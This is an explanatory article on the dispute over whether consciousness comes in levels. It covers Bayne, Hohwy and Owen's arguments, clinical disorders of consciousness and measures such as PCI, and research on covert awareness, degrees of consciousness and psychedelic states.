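# Tim Bayne and colleagues against a single level of consciousness

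## What does "level of consciousness" mean in medicine and brain science?

Doctors and brain scientists use "level of consciousness" to mean a position on a single scale that runs from coma at the bottom to alert wakefulness at the top. In 2016 the philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy, of Monash University in Australia, and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen, of the University of Western Ontario in Canada, argued against this idea in a paper called *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* They argued on conceptual grounds that consciousness does not come in degrees. They also argued that conscious conditions differ in too many respects to be ranked on one scale.

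Consciousness, in this dispute, means having a subjective point of view. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be a conscious creature. A stone has no such point of view, and presumably neither does a patient under deep anaesthesia. Much of the trouble with the word "level" is that people use it in answering three separate questions: whether a creature is conscious at all, whether one creature can be more conscious than another, and whether dreaming, sedation and the other conscious conditions can be put in order. Answering "yes" to the first does not settle the other two.

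### Local and global states

Local states of consciousness are particular experiences, each with its own content and feel, such as the sound of a trumpet, the sight of something red or a pain in the foot. A global state is a creature's overall conscious condition, such as alert wakefulness, mild sedation, the condition of someone on a psychedelic drug, or dreaming in REM (rapid eye movement) sleep. Bayne and Hohwy called these conditions "modes" in their 2016 chapter *Modes of consciousness*, but Bayne now prefers "global states". In a 2017 interview, Hohwy and Koroma's *On different ways of being conscious*, Hohwy explained that a global state is more than the sum of a person's current experiences. It is a way of having those experiences, so an alert listener and a drowsy one may hear the same trumpet differently.

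Bayne and Hohwy offered a test for telling global states from contents, which is that global states exclude one another and contents mostly do not. In a later interview, *How to study consciousness as a natural phenomenon* (Bayne, Bucci and Koroma, 2019), Bayne gave the examples that a person can hear a trumpet with or without tasting ice cream, but nobody can be in alert wakefulness and mildly sedated at the same time.

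The test is hard to apply to dolphins and some birds, which sleep with part of the brain while the rest stays awake and so seem to be in two global states at once. Bayne considered two solutions and disliked both. Ascribing global states only to the whole animal risks ignoring what neuroscience seems to be finding out about their basis in the brain, while ascribing them to each hemisphere cuts the link between a global state and what the whole animal can do. Hohwy suggested counting the mixture as a global state of its own, which he conceded was "almost cheating". The test works well enough for the human conditions on the usual scale.

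### The clinical ladder

That scale grew out of the care of people with severe brain injuries. A patient in coma is neither awake nor aware. In 1972 Bryan Jennett and Fred Plum described patients who had come out of coma and whose eyes were open, but who gave no sign of awareness. They called this the vegetative state (VS), which many clinicians now call "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome". In 2002 a group of clinicians added the minimally conscious state (MCS), for patients who show limited or intermittent signs of awareness, and a category for those who have emerged from it. In 2011 researchers proposed splitting MCS into "minus" and "plus".

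Clinicians diagnose patients by their behaviour. The standard test is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R), a bedside examination of 23 items in six groups: hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. *The influence of the CRS-R score on functional outcome* lists the behaviours used for each diagnosis. A patient who shows only reflexes, such as startling or withdrawing a limb, is in VS. Following an object with the eyes or reaching for the spot that hurts is enough for MCS minus. MCS plus requires more, such as obeying a command or speaking an intelligible word. A patient who communicates reliably or uses everyday objects for their proper purpose has emerged from MCS.

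The examination also yields a total between 0 and 23, but clinicians cannot diagnose from it because the diagnosis depends on which behaviours the patient shows. A total of 7, 8 or 9 is compatible with both VS and MCS. The same is true at the top of the range. *Prediction of emergence from the minimally conscious state at 6 months* (2026) codes "consciousness levels" in five steps from coma to emergence, and 37 of its 118 patients who emerged scored below the maximum, some as low as 16.

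The boundaries between the categories also don't all mark differences in the same property. According to Bayne, Hohwy and Owen (2017), in *Reforming the Taxonomy in Disorders of Consciousness*, the boundary between coma and VS is meant to mark a difference in wakefulness, and the taxonomy treats both as unconscious. The boundary between VS and MCS is meant to mark whether the patient is conscious at all. From MCS upwards, the boundaries are meant to mark differences in the range and sophistication of what the patient can experience and do.

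The Belgian neurologist Steven Laureys separated two of these strands in 2005, in a chart that plots wakefulness on one axis and awareness on the other. Coma has neither, ordinary waking life has both, and VS has high wakefulness without awareness. The chart improves on a single line, but it added to the confusion over words. The review *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* (2024) describes the model as using "level" for the wakefulness axis and awareness, or content, for the other. A patient in VS therefore has a high level of consciousness on the chart but a very low one on the single line. The same review argues that the awareness axis is hardly one quantity, since its advocates use it for vividness, emotional tone, hallucinations and déjà vu together.

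### From the bedside to the laboratory

Researchers extended the idea of a level of consciousness beyond brain injury. Anaesthetists grade sedation by what it takes to get a response, such as a loudly spoken name, a gentle shake or a painful stimulus. Epilepsy specialists have a questionnaire that scores the level of consciousness during a seizure separately from its content. Researchers also placed sleep, infants and animals on the scale, with a newborn or a mouse somewhere below a waking adult. According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025), growing research on brain-injured patients unsettled the older view that one either has consciousness or lacks it, and suggested that some states are "more" conscious than others.

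A scale for all these cases needs a measure that does not depend on the subject's cooperation. The best known is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), a single number for the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, computed it in four steps.

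1. They applied a magnetic pulse to the cortex through the skull and recorded the first 300 milliseconds of the response with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), averaging over many pulses.
2. From the scalp recording they estimated which points on the cortex responded, and when. A statistical test turned the estimate into a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each cortical source, a column for each moment, and a 1 wherever the activity was significant.
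3. They compressed the grid with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of the methods that shrink computer files, which counts the distinct patterns needed to rebuild it.
4. They corrected the count for the proportion of ones, since a nearly empty or nearly full grid compresses easily whatever its structure.

If c is the number of distinct patterns, L the number of cells in the grid and p the proportion of ones, then

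PCI = c × log₂ L / (L × H), where H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The quantity L × H / log₂ L is roughly the count that a random grid with the same proportion of ones would give. So a value near 1 means the response has almost no repetition, and a value near 0 means a short description can capture it.

The index can be low for two reasons. If the pulse activates only the patch of cortex beneath the coil, the grid is mostly blank, and the brain has lost what Casali and colleagues call integration. If the pulse sets off the same wave everywhere, the grid is full but repetitive, and the brain has lost differentiation. They observed both in one person, who scored 0.51 when awake. In deep sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response and a score of 0.21. A much stronger pulse produced a large, uniform wave across the cortex, but the score was still only 0.23.

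| Condition | Range of PCI |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake (32 people) | 0.44–0.67 |
| Locked-in syndrome: aware but almost wholly paralysed (2 patients) | 0.51–0.62 |
| Minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 |
| Intermediate sedation with propofol (6 people) | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state (6 patients) | 0.19–0.31 |
| Sleep without rapid eye movements | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep sedation or anaesthesia (midazolam, propofol or xenon) | 0.12–0.31 |

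The idea for the index comes from integrated information theory, which says that a system's consciousness is the amount of information, written Φ, that its causal structure carries as a whole and that its parts do not carry separately. Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, and PCI serves as a rough stand-in. The theory's main rival, global workspace theory, says that a content is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to the systems for reasoning, memory, report and action. Bayne and the neuroscientist Olivia Carter have described both theories as one-dimensional. This is clearly true of integrated information theory, which includes an explicit quantity of consciousness, but less obvious for global workspace theory, which does not. Even Φ is not what a neurologist means by level. Giulio Tononi, who originated integrated information theory, accepts that a simple grid of logic gates could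 have any amount of Φ while doing nothing.

### What the scale gets right

The ladder lets a ward team describe a patient in a word or two. It also has some value for prognosis, since a patient in MCS is more likely than one in VS to recover the ability to communicate. Few people would dispute the order of most of its rungs.

The brain measures also support the idea of levels more than critics sometimes acknowledge. The table follows roughly the order that a believer in levels would predict, and the two locked-in patients, whom a careless examiner might think unconscious, score similarly to healthy people. In six volunteers given propofol, PCI fell as the dose rose, with intermediate values when they responded only to a loud voice or a gentle shake. *Hierarchical fluctuation shapes a dynamic flow linked to states of consciousness* (2023) also reports a single gradient of variability across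 the cortex, along which sleep, anaesthesia, drowsiness and psychedelic states all lie.

But a number that tracks consciousness does not necessarily measure how much of it there is. The strongest evidence for PCI concerns whether a person is conscious at all. *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) describes a test on 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious. Reading a value of 0.40 as "less conscious" than 0.55 requires a further assumption, because the volunteers with intermediate values were also less responsive, and probably less attentive and more confused.

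### Patients whom behaviour misplaces

A more immediate weakness of the bedside examination is that patients can remain conscious after losing the ability to show it. In 2006 Owen and his colleagues put a young woman with a diagnosis of VS into a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, and asked her to imagine playing tennis. Her brain responded as healthy volunteers' brains do. In the full procedure, the patient switches every 30 seconds between imagining tennis and imagining walking through the rooms of their home. Imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, a region involved in planning movement. The imaginary walk activates a different set of regions, including the parahippocampal gyrus, which helps with finding one's way. A later study tried the method on 54 patients, and five succeeded, according to *Consensus on covert awareness*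 (2025).

The researchers told one of the five patients, whom doctors had diagnosed as being in VS, to use one kind of imagery for "yes" and the other for "no". They then asked six questions about the patient's life, such as whether the father's name was Alexander. The scans indicated the correct answer to five of the questions. For the sixth, there was no significant activity in the relevant regions, so the patient gave no detectable answer rather than a wrong one. An automatic reaction to the word "tennis" could not produce this result, because the questions themselves did not indicate which kind of imagery to use. As Bayne and colleagues argue, a doctor who accepts a squeeze of the hand on request as a sign of consciousness has no good reason to reject the same response to an instruction when it appears on a scan.

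Another experiment used no commands. Lorina Naci, Owen and others showed healthy volunteers and two patients in VS an eight-minute Alfred Hitchcock film in which a small boy mistakes his uncle's loaded revolver for a toy. Activity in the volunteers' frontal and parietal regions, which are active in planning and reasoning, rose and fell together as the plot unfolded, but not when they watched a scrambled version. In one patient, who had a 16-year history of VS diagnoses, brain activity closely followed the volunteers' pattern. This is weaker evidence than the answers to the questions, because it comes from one person and depends on inferring a similar experience from similar brain activity.

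A defender of levels can accept all of this and assign the patients a higher level of consciousness. The scans discredit the use of behaviour alone to determine a person's level, though *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026) still describes behaviour as the clinical gold standard.

In 2017 Bayne and colleagues cited an estimate that about 15 per cent of patients who meet the behavioural criteria for VS can respond to commands in a scanner or on EEG. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues' *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, is the largest study since and pooled 353 patients from six centres. Of the 241 who followed no commands at the bedside, 60, or 25 per cent, did so on a scan or EEG. The newer figure also covers patients in MCS minus, whom doctors already took to be conscious, and 32 of those 101 responded.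 Among the 140 in coma or VS, 28 responded, or 20 per cent.

That number could be too low or too high. Only 38 per cent of the patients who obeyed commands at the bedside also did so on a scan or EEG, so the tests evidently miss many conscious people. The rate also ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another, and the patients were a convenience sample. False alarms could make the number too high. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, ran ten published EEG analyses on recordings from patients who had been given no command. Seven analyses found a "response" in 7 per cent of patients or fewer, but the other three found one in 14 to 23 per cent. The analysis with the highest rate, a test from 2011, is among the EEG methods that Bodien and colleagues cite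 for their centres. A corrected version reduced its false alarms to below 1 per cent in new patients and still detected most genuine responses. The scanner results do not depend on any of these analyses, but 13 of the 60 covert responders had an EEG and no scan.

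## Can one creature be more conscious than another?

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen answered that it cannot. Their argument needs no evidence from patients or brain scans, because it turns on what it is to be conscious:

1. To be conscious is to have a subjective point of view.
2. Having a subjective point of view is all-or-nothing.
3. So nobody is more conscious than anybody else.

Bayne and colleagues compared consciousness to membership of the United Nations. France has a permanent seat on the Security Council and Malta does not, but France is not more of a member than Malta. In *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023), the philosopher Andrew Lee named this argument the "determinacy objection" and tried to refute it.

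Bayne and his co-authors accepted that people differ in how much they experience. A sighted person walking into a room is conscious of colours and distant objects that a blind companion misses, but that does not make the blind person less conscious. As Hohwy put it in Monash University's *Changing our understanding of consciousness*, what varies is "how much you're conscious of". They are surely right, because otherwise people would become a little less conscious whenever they shut their eyes. A newborn or a sedated patient is therefore not less conscious merely because they take in less.

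Drowsiness seems a harder case. The philosopher Peter Carruthers discussed it in The Brains Blog's *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), using the example of someone on a hospital trolley as the anaesthetic takes effect. Carruthers was happy to call this person "just barely conscious", meaning barely awake. But being half awake definitely feels like something, so on this view wakefulness has faded while experience is still simply present.

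### Clear and unclear perception

Someone who thinks consciousness comes in degrees can ask how conscious a person is of each content, instead of counting the contents. A person may see a friend's face clearly across a sunny street and, on another day, barely make out a shape in fog. Perhaps that person is highly conscious of the face and only slightly conscious of the shape, and a creature's level of consciousness depends on such differences.

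Psychologists have tested the idea by showing people faint or very brief images and asking how well they saw them. According to *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, some experimenters found a jump from "not seen" to "seen", while others found a range of intermediate experiences. Some of this disagreement may come from the different scales they used. Sergent and Dehaene, who found a jump, used a 21-point scale with labels only at the ends. Ramsøy and Overgaard, who found intermediate experiences, developed a scale with four described answers, including "brief glimpse".

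In their 2016 paper, Bayne, Hohwy and Owen offered two explanations for reports of vague perception. The person may be unsure what they saw, or they may be fully conscious of coarse information, for example that something dark moved on the left.

People who say "I hardly saw it" do not seem to be expressing only uncertainty. *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* describes an experiment in which people judged the orientation of a low-contrast pattern and could be confident of their answer while reporting that they had seen nothing. If "I hardly saw it" only meant "I'm not sure", their ratings of visibility and confidence should agree.

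The idea of coarse information has held up better. *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* describes one version, the partial awareness hypothesis, in which the features of an image enter consciousness separately. A person might catch the colour of a word and miss its meaning. If asked to give the whole word a single rating, they would choose one in the middle, even though each feature was either conscious or not. The hypothesis could also explain confidence without visibility, if only the pattern's orientation reached consciousness. But it is still a hypothesis, and the experiments do not rule out awareness that is truly graded.

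Bayne and his co-authors had a stronger answer, which works even if awareness of contents comes in degrees. Suppose a patient in a vegetative state has only one experience, a clear and sharp pain. If a creature's level of consciousness depended on how clearly it is aware of what it experiences, this patient would be fully conscious, as conscious as a healthy person reading a newspaper, which is not what any neurologist means by "level". A defender could also count the contents, but would then need a rule for combining number with clarity.

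### The exchange with Fazekas and Overgaard

Peter Fazekas and Morten Overgaard replied to the paper in a letter later in 2016. As *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* recounts, they accepted that global states vary on several dimensions. They were not defending the clinical ladder, so the patient with one clear pain does not count against their view. They objected that Bayne and colleagues had left out another kind of variation, the degree to which someone is aware of a given content. In their view, this degree depends on how far, and in what way, a perception falls short of normal, clear perception.

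They and their colleagues later proposed three such dimensions, each with a counterpart in the brain activity that carries the content.

| Dimension | Example of a low value | Proposed neural counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | A sound so faint that it hardly stands out | Amplitude of the activity |
| Specificity | Seeing "an animal" but not which kind | Precision, meaning low variance in the activity |
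| Stability over time | An image that is gone in a flash | Duration of the activity |

The scheme is testable, and it also applies to dreams, where there is no outside stimulus. Its links to the brain may be too simple, though. The same review cites Anzulewicz and Wierzchoń, who object that attention alters perception differently at different stages of processing, and that context and expectation also affect what a person experiences.

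Bayne, Hohwy and Owen replied in October 2016 in *Response to Fazekas and Overgaard*. They held that only the content of experience varies in these cases. In their view, a person whose view of an animal is blurred has poorer content than one whose view is sharp, but is no less a subject of experience, since nobody can have "more of" a subjective point of view.

Whether this reply works depends on what belongs to the content of an experience. Fazekas and Overgaard had reason to resist it if vividness is separate from content. *Perceptual Representations and the Vividness of Stimulus-Triggered and Stimulus-Independent Experiences*, which they wrote with Nemeth, describes vividness as a feature of consciousness "regardless of its actual content". But in *Vividness and content*, Fazekas (2024) broke vividness down into intensity and specificity and argued that it is part of what a person perceives,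 which is close to what Bayne and his co-authors needed. That leaves stability over time, and a brief experience seems to be merely shorter rather than less conscious.

In *Mental strength*, the philosopher Jorge Morales proposes a better candidate for the single scale that Bayne and his co-authors reject. Pains vary in intensity and mental images in vividness, and Morales argues that a single quantity, common to every conscious experience, underlies all such differences. If pains and mental images share this quantity, it is hard to dismiss as a detail of what they represent. But a mild ache may be a less intense experience without being a less conscious one. Bayne and his co-authors therefore have a slightly stronger case here, though their reply depends on the claim that a point of view cannot come in degrees, which this exchange does not prove.

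### Is consciousness more like membership or like mass?

Lee attacks that claim. Calling something "all-or-nothing" may mean that there is always a fact about whether a thing has it, or that everything that has it has it equally. In the introductory essay *The Light & the Room*, Lee separates these two meanings with the example of mass. Everything either has mass or lacks it, with no cases in between, yet a truck has more mass than a bicycle.

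This seriously weakens the determinacy objection. If the second premise means only that a creature always either has a point of view or lacks one, the conclusion doesn't follow. An object likewise either has mass or lacks it, yet some objects have more mass than others. If the premise means that no creature has more of a point of view than another, it assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. The comparison with United Nations membership is persuasive because membership is all-or-nothing in both senses, but it gives no reason to think that consciousness resembles membership rather than mass.

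All four combinations are possible. The examples in the right-hand column come from an earlier commentary by Lee (2020), *Does sentience come in degrees?*

| | Always a fact about whether it applies | Has borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Comes in degrees** | Having mass | Being tall |
| **Does not come in degrees** | Membership of the United Nations | Being a scientist |

The commentary also warns against confusing degrees with continuity. A dimmer switch with ten fixed settings gives degrees of light without a smooth range.

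Lee was more cautious in 2020. Citing Bayne, Hohwy and Owen, Lee advised against talking about degrees of consciousness because nobody had explained what a more conscious creature would have more of. Intensity, complexity and duration come in degrees, but it does not follow that consciousness does. Lee later pointed out that trees vary in height and age, but no tree is "greater in treehood" than another.

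Ordinary language seems to favour the sceptics. "There is more something it is like to be a dog than to be a bee" is barely English. Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, reply that "conscious" sometimes works as what linguists call a minimal-standard gradable adjective, like "wet". Any water at all makes a towel wet, yet one towel can be wetter than another. If "conscious" can work this way, the faintest experience is enough to make a creature conscious, and it still makes sense to ask whether another creature is more conscious. This answers the objection, but it does not show that any creature is in fact more conscious than another, since people can talk sensibly about a quantity that does not exist.

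### What would there be more of?

Lee proposes that being more conscious means having more of whatever consciousness is. The essay uses a lit room to illustrate two things the word "consciousness" can refer to. The light stands for what makes a creature feel some way at all, and the whole illuminated room stands for the particular way it feels. Nobody doubts that the contents of rooms differ, but there is a dispute about whether the light can be brighter in one creature than in another. The size of the room can't measure how conscious a creature is, because a dark room also has a size, so a creature with no experience would count as having some consciousness.

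Whether one creature can be more conscious than another depends on which theory of consciousness is true. On integrated information theory it can, because a system with more integrated information (Φ) is more conscious. On higher-order theories, a creature is conscious if it has mental states that represent its other mental states, so the question is whether that kind of self-awareness comes in degrees. On global workspace theory, a creature is conscious if it has a workspace that broadcasts information across its brain. A creature with a fuller workspace would be conscious of more, but to be more conscious it would need to have a workspace to a greater degree, perhaps because more of its mental systems could draw on the same information.

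Lee reviewed various theories in 2023 and concluded that most of them imply degrees of consciousness. This conclusion is harder to accept than the criticism of the determinacy objection. The neuronal version of global workspace theory, as *Gradedness of gist perception* describes it, allows only full awareness of a stimulus or none, with an almost instant switch between them. A theorist can also agree that information sharing comes in degrees but insist that consciousness consists in having enough of it. Students who score 60 and 90 in an exam with a pass mark of 50 have both passed, and neither has passed more than the other. Such a theory involves a quantity but does not imply degrees of consciousness. Most theories were not written to settle whether consciousness itself varies with the quantity or only requires enough of it. Lee is accordingly more guarded in the essay than in the 2023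 paper, and says that nobody can be sure until we know what consciousness is.

### Borderline cases

The pass mark raises the separate question of whether there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that there is not. He sees only four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest, or some systems are in between, as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. He sets aside the first two as highly counterintuitive and argues against a sharp line. Nearly every scientific theory bases consciousness on something that varies gradually, such as how widely the brain shares information or how flexibly an animal learns, and none of them gives an exact amount at which experience should begin. Brain responses in experiments are also sometimes intermediate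 between the typical conscious and unconscious patterns, which is some evidence against consciousness starting suddenly, as water freezes.

In a borderline case of consciousness, it would be neither true nor false that there was any experience. This differs from a vague experience. Someone who pictures a speckled hen without picturing any definite number of speckles is definitely having an experience.

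Many philosophers find this impossible to conceive. A review of *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares consciousness to a glow and observes that "a dim light is still a definite light". In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon (2016) argues for this intuition. Any borderline case of an ordinary word, he says, can be described in a way that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. For "bald", we can say how much hair a man has left. He says no physical description could do this for consciousness, because we can always conceive of a "zombie" that fits the description but has no experience.

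Schwitzgebel replies that the critics demand too much. To imagine a borderline case of consciousness from the inside, we would have to imagine what it is like, but if it is like something, it is a definite case. So we should expect to fail whether or not borderline cases exist. He has the better argument for anyone who accepts that consciousness depends on gradual physical processes, though it will not persuade those who put more trust in the conceivability of zombies.

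None of this supports the view that consciousness comes in levels. Critics use the dim light to show that consciousness has a sharp boundary, but brightness also comes in degrees. If Schwitzgebel is right, there may be a moment when a patient going under anaesthetic is neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, but it would not follow that the surgeon is more conscious than the nurse.

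## Can different states of consciousness be ranked on one scale?

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen's second argument would apply even if consciousness came in degrees. They held that global states differ in too many respects to all be ranked on one scale. Lee calls this the "ordering objection". One of their examples compares dreaming in REM sleep with light sedation. A dreamer may have vivid experiences of people and places, but has lost touch with their surroundings and rarely notices that the dream makes no sense. A lightly sedated patient has duller experiences, but can hear the doctor and answer a question. It is hard to say which of them is more conscious, and learning more about either would not obviously help.

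Bayne and colleagues compared ranking states of consciousness to ranking the Chinese and Brazilian economies. An economist can rank the two countries by output, growth or unemployment, but would not expect any one of these rankings to replace the others.

The ordering objection does not depend on the determinacy objection, which Lee's example of mass weakened. It also does not address whether a creature is conscious at all, since the dreamer and the patient both clearly are.

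### A space with several dimensions

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen proposed replacing the scale with a space of several dimensions, in which each global state occupies a region. One group of dimensions concerns content gating, which is how a global state restricts the kinds of content that can become conscious.

Their evidence came partly from studies of speech. In 2007 Matthew Davis and colleagues scanned volunteers who listened to sentences and to matched noise while awake, lightly sedated with propofol and deeply sedated. The temporal lobes responded more to speech than to noise at all three stages. When the volunteers were awake, some regions also responded more strongly to sentences with ambiguous words, which take extra work to understand, but this difference disappeared under light sedation. In similar tests on patients after coma, some patients' brains distinguished speech from noise but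 showed no sign of dealing with the ambiguity, while a few did both.

The scans show which kinds of processing survive sedation. Because the brain can process speech without the person experiencing it, the scans don't quite establish that a sedated person can still hear a voice but no longer follow what it says.

The other dimensions are functional, meaning they describe what a person can use conscious contents for. The standard example is absence seizures, epileptic episodes in which a person stares and stops responding, usually for a few seconds. Some people can keep tapping a rhythm during a seizure but fail at a task that requires them to pick out a target. They may still have experiences that can guide a simple movement but not reasoning or speech. They may also be briefly unconscious and tapping automatically, so absence seizures are more useful as an illustration of the idea than as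 evidence for it. Dreams are better evidence, because people often wake and describe rich experiences that they reasoned about very badly while dreaming.

These dimensions affect one another. If a sedative weakens working memory, the patient loses the start of a sentence before hearing the end. The patient then never experiences the sentence's meaning and cannot reason about it or reply to it. Near the bottom of the space, a loss on one dimension therefore tends to bring losses on the others, and the conditions fall in roughly the same order as on the clinical ladder. This would explain why a single scale seems to fit coma, deep anaesthesia and severe brain injury, even if it does not measure a single quantity.

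### Redrawing the clinical categories

In 2017 Bayne and colleagues applied the idea to diagnosis. Their modest proposal was to keep the existing categories but let doctors use brain scans and EEG as well as behaviour to assign patients to them. A review of assessment scales had concluded that the evidence for brain measures was too weak for this. They replied that the evidence for some bedside signs is also weak. For example, doctors treat following an object with the eyes as a sign of consciousness, although people control many of their eye movements unconsciously.

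Their radical proposals would replace the categories. One would sort patients into new groups according to which abilities occur together, with provisional names such as "DOC-A" and "DOC-B" (for "disorder of consciousness"). Patients in one group might have varied sensations and emotions but poor control over their thoughts and actions, while patients in another might have good control but a narrow range of sensations and emotions. Neither group would rank above the other. Researchers would identify the groups statistically, much as palaeontologists had just redrawn the dinosaur family tree by comparing 457 anatomical features.

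Another version turns the categories into regions of the multidimensional space. At present, a doctor cannot record that one patient in MCS is close to the border with VS and another is about to emerge. A patient near the centre of the DOC-A region would be "more DOC-A" than one at the edge. The patient at the centre would be a more typical case but not necessarily more conscious, so this does not bring back degrees of consciousness. The doctor could also record that one patient does better on one kind of control and a second patient on another.

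Bayne and his colleagues opposed a separate category, "cognitive motor dissociation", for patients who respond only in a scanner. They argued that a diagnosis should describe the patient's consciousness, not how doctors detected it. The term has caught on anyway, and Bodien and her colleagues used it in the title of their 2024 study.

That study's scans and EEGs also missed most of the patients who obeyed commands at the bedside, which is a practical problem for the radical proposals. The 2017 paper illustrates its space with eight dimensions, and if tests miss abilities this often, doctors could place many patients on only a few of them. A doctor might reasonably prefer a crude category to a precise position based on incomplete data.

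### Psilocybin and LSD

A good way to test whether consciousness varies on one scale or along several dimensions is to find a state in which some aspects of it increase while others decrease. Bayne and Carter (2018), in *Dimensions of consciousness and the psychedelic state*, argued that LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, produce such a state. Brain injury and anaesthesia are less useful tests, because both views predict that most abilities will decline together.

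They reviewed laboratory findings on perception, thinking and experiences of unity. People on these drugs report more intense and vivid perception, and seem to take in more at once, but their attention, memory, decision-making and abstract thinking get worse. Their sense of space, time and self also changes, and they sometimes feel they are merging with their surroundings. It is unclear whether that change is an improvement or an impairment.

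The evidence for the impairments is fairly strong. In one of Carter's own experiments, psilocybin made eight volunteers worse at tracking several moving objects but had no significant effect on their spatial working memory. *A Systematic Review of the Neurocognitive Effects of Psychedelics in Healthy Populations* also describes a 2018 experiment in which 20 volunteers took psilocybin at three doses and showed impaired learning of associations and free recall. A larger review, *Cognitive functioning associated with acute and subacute effects of classic psychedelics*, also covers related drugs. Of 23 studies of attention, 15 found an impairment and the rest found no effect. Results for executive function, which includes planning and suppressing impulses, were less uniform. Sixteen of 24 studies found impairments on at least one test, but five found improvements on some.

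The evidence for the gains is weaker, since much of it comes from questionnaires. Perception also does not improve in every respect. In 2004, Carter and colleagues found that psilocybin impaired the perception of high-level motion, such as the overall drift of a cloud of dots, but not of low-level motion. "Perception" may therefore be too broad to count as one dimension.

Bayne and Carter concluded that the psychedelic state is not a "higher" state of consciousness. Some readers were angry because they took this to mean that it was a lower one. In Carter and Preller's interview *The Dimensions of Consciousness* (2020), Carter said that it was a mistake to ask whether the state is higher or lower. Carter also doubted that any state could improve consciousness in every respect, because richer sensation may interfere with concentration, just as people turn music down when they need to think.

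The mixed results are awkward for both theories that Bayne and Carter regard as one-dimensional. On global workspace theory, if psychedelics put more into consciousness, one might expect the systems for memory and reasoning to have more information to use, yet they perform worse. A defender can plausibly reply that the drugs disrupt the systems that receive the broadcast, not the broadcast itself, but must then accept that a description of someone's global state has to include more than how much the brain broadcasts.

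Defenders of integrated information theory may say that Φ determines how conscious someone is, regardless of their memory or attention. Bayne and his co-authors can answer that such a scale would leave out most of what distinguishes one global state from another. Two people could have the same Φ while one reasoned clearly and the other could barely follow a sentence. This does not refute the theory, because it also describes the structure of an experience, and its defenders could look for the missing differences there.

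### Brain signals above the waking baseline

A year before Bayne and Carter's review, a study of brain signals seemed to support a single scale. Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses*, reanalysed magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They compared recordings of volunteers who had taken psilocybin, LSD or a low dose of the anaesthetic ketamine with recordings of the same people on a placebo.

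They estimated the activity at 90 places in the brain and cut the recordings into two-second segments of 1,200 measurements each. They replaced each measurement with a one if activity was above its average, or a zero if it was below. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm then counted the distinct patterns, as it does for the PCI, but no magnetic pulse was used. They calculated their most consistent measure separately for each place.

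| Drug | Volunteers | Share with more diverse signals than on placebo | Significant for the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psilocybin (2 milligrams, by injection) | 14 | 86% | No |
| Ketamine | 19 | 100% | Yes |
| LSD (75 micrograms, by injection) | 15 | 93% | Yes |

The drugs also weaken the brain's alpha rhythm, which could raise the count by itself. To check this, the researchers compared the recordings with artificial signals that had the same rhythms but scrambled timing. The change in rhythm explained only part of the increase.

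Earlier studies of sleep and anaesthesia had found only reductions from the waking baseline. Schartner and colleagues concluded that the scale also extends above that baseline, and their abstract refers to "an elevated level of consciousness", as measured by signal diversity. *The Independent* reported the first evidence that LSD produces "higher" levels of consciousness. In Scientific American's *What Psychedelic Research Can and Cannot Tell Us about Consciousness*, several of the researchers complained that such headlines exploited an ambiguity in the word "higher". Their paper had advised caution about calling the psychedelic state higher.

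They were right to be cautious, because a completely random signal would get the highest possible score, and nobody thinks a brain producing pure noise would be supremely conscious. Unlike the PCI, the measure also leaves out integration. The Psychologist quotes Anil Seth, a co-author, describing brain activity in the psychedelic state as less predictable and less "integrated" than in normal waking. So the results do not show that Φ goes up, and on integrated information theory it might go down.

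The volunteers' own ratings are consistent with this. For psilocybin and ketamine, people whose brain signals became more diverse tended to report a more intense experience. But the researchers calculated intensity by averaging 14 questionnaire items, including both "My imagination was extremely vivid" and "My thinking was muddled", so someone could get a high score partly by being confused. The diversity of brain signals may be a good guide to how strongly a drug is working, but that is different from how conscious the person is.

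### Is there one psychedelic state?

In *The multi-dimensional approach to drug-induced states*, a 2020 commentary on Bayne and Carter's review, Fortier-Davy and Millière agreed that one scale is not enough but objected to the phrase "the psychedelic state". The effects of LSD depend heavily on the dose. Between 25 and 75 micrograms, the world generally seems strange but looks undistorted. From there up to about 150 micrograms, real objects appear to change shape, and at higher doses people may see things that are not there. Psilocybin also does little at low doses. In *A Randomized, Double-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Single-Ascending-Dose Study to Identify a Subperceptual Dose*, doses of up to 4 milligrams barely altered perception and left sustained attention intact.

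Different doses can even move a person in opposite directions on the same dimension. Small amounts of psilocybin or LSD may make people think about themselves more, while larger amounts can temporarily stop such thoughts. Perception usually becomes richer, but Fortier-Davy and Millière quote a single anecdote from a website in which someone took roughly 500 micrograms of LSD and could hardly see anything. Better evidence comes from DMT, another psychedelic, which at a high dose can cause strong bodily sensations and then, moments later, a complete loss of them.

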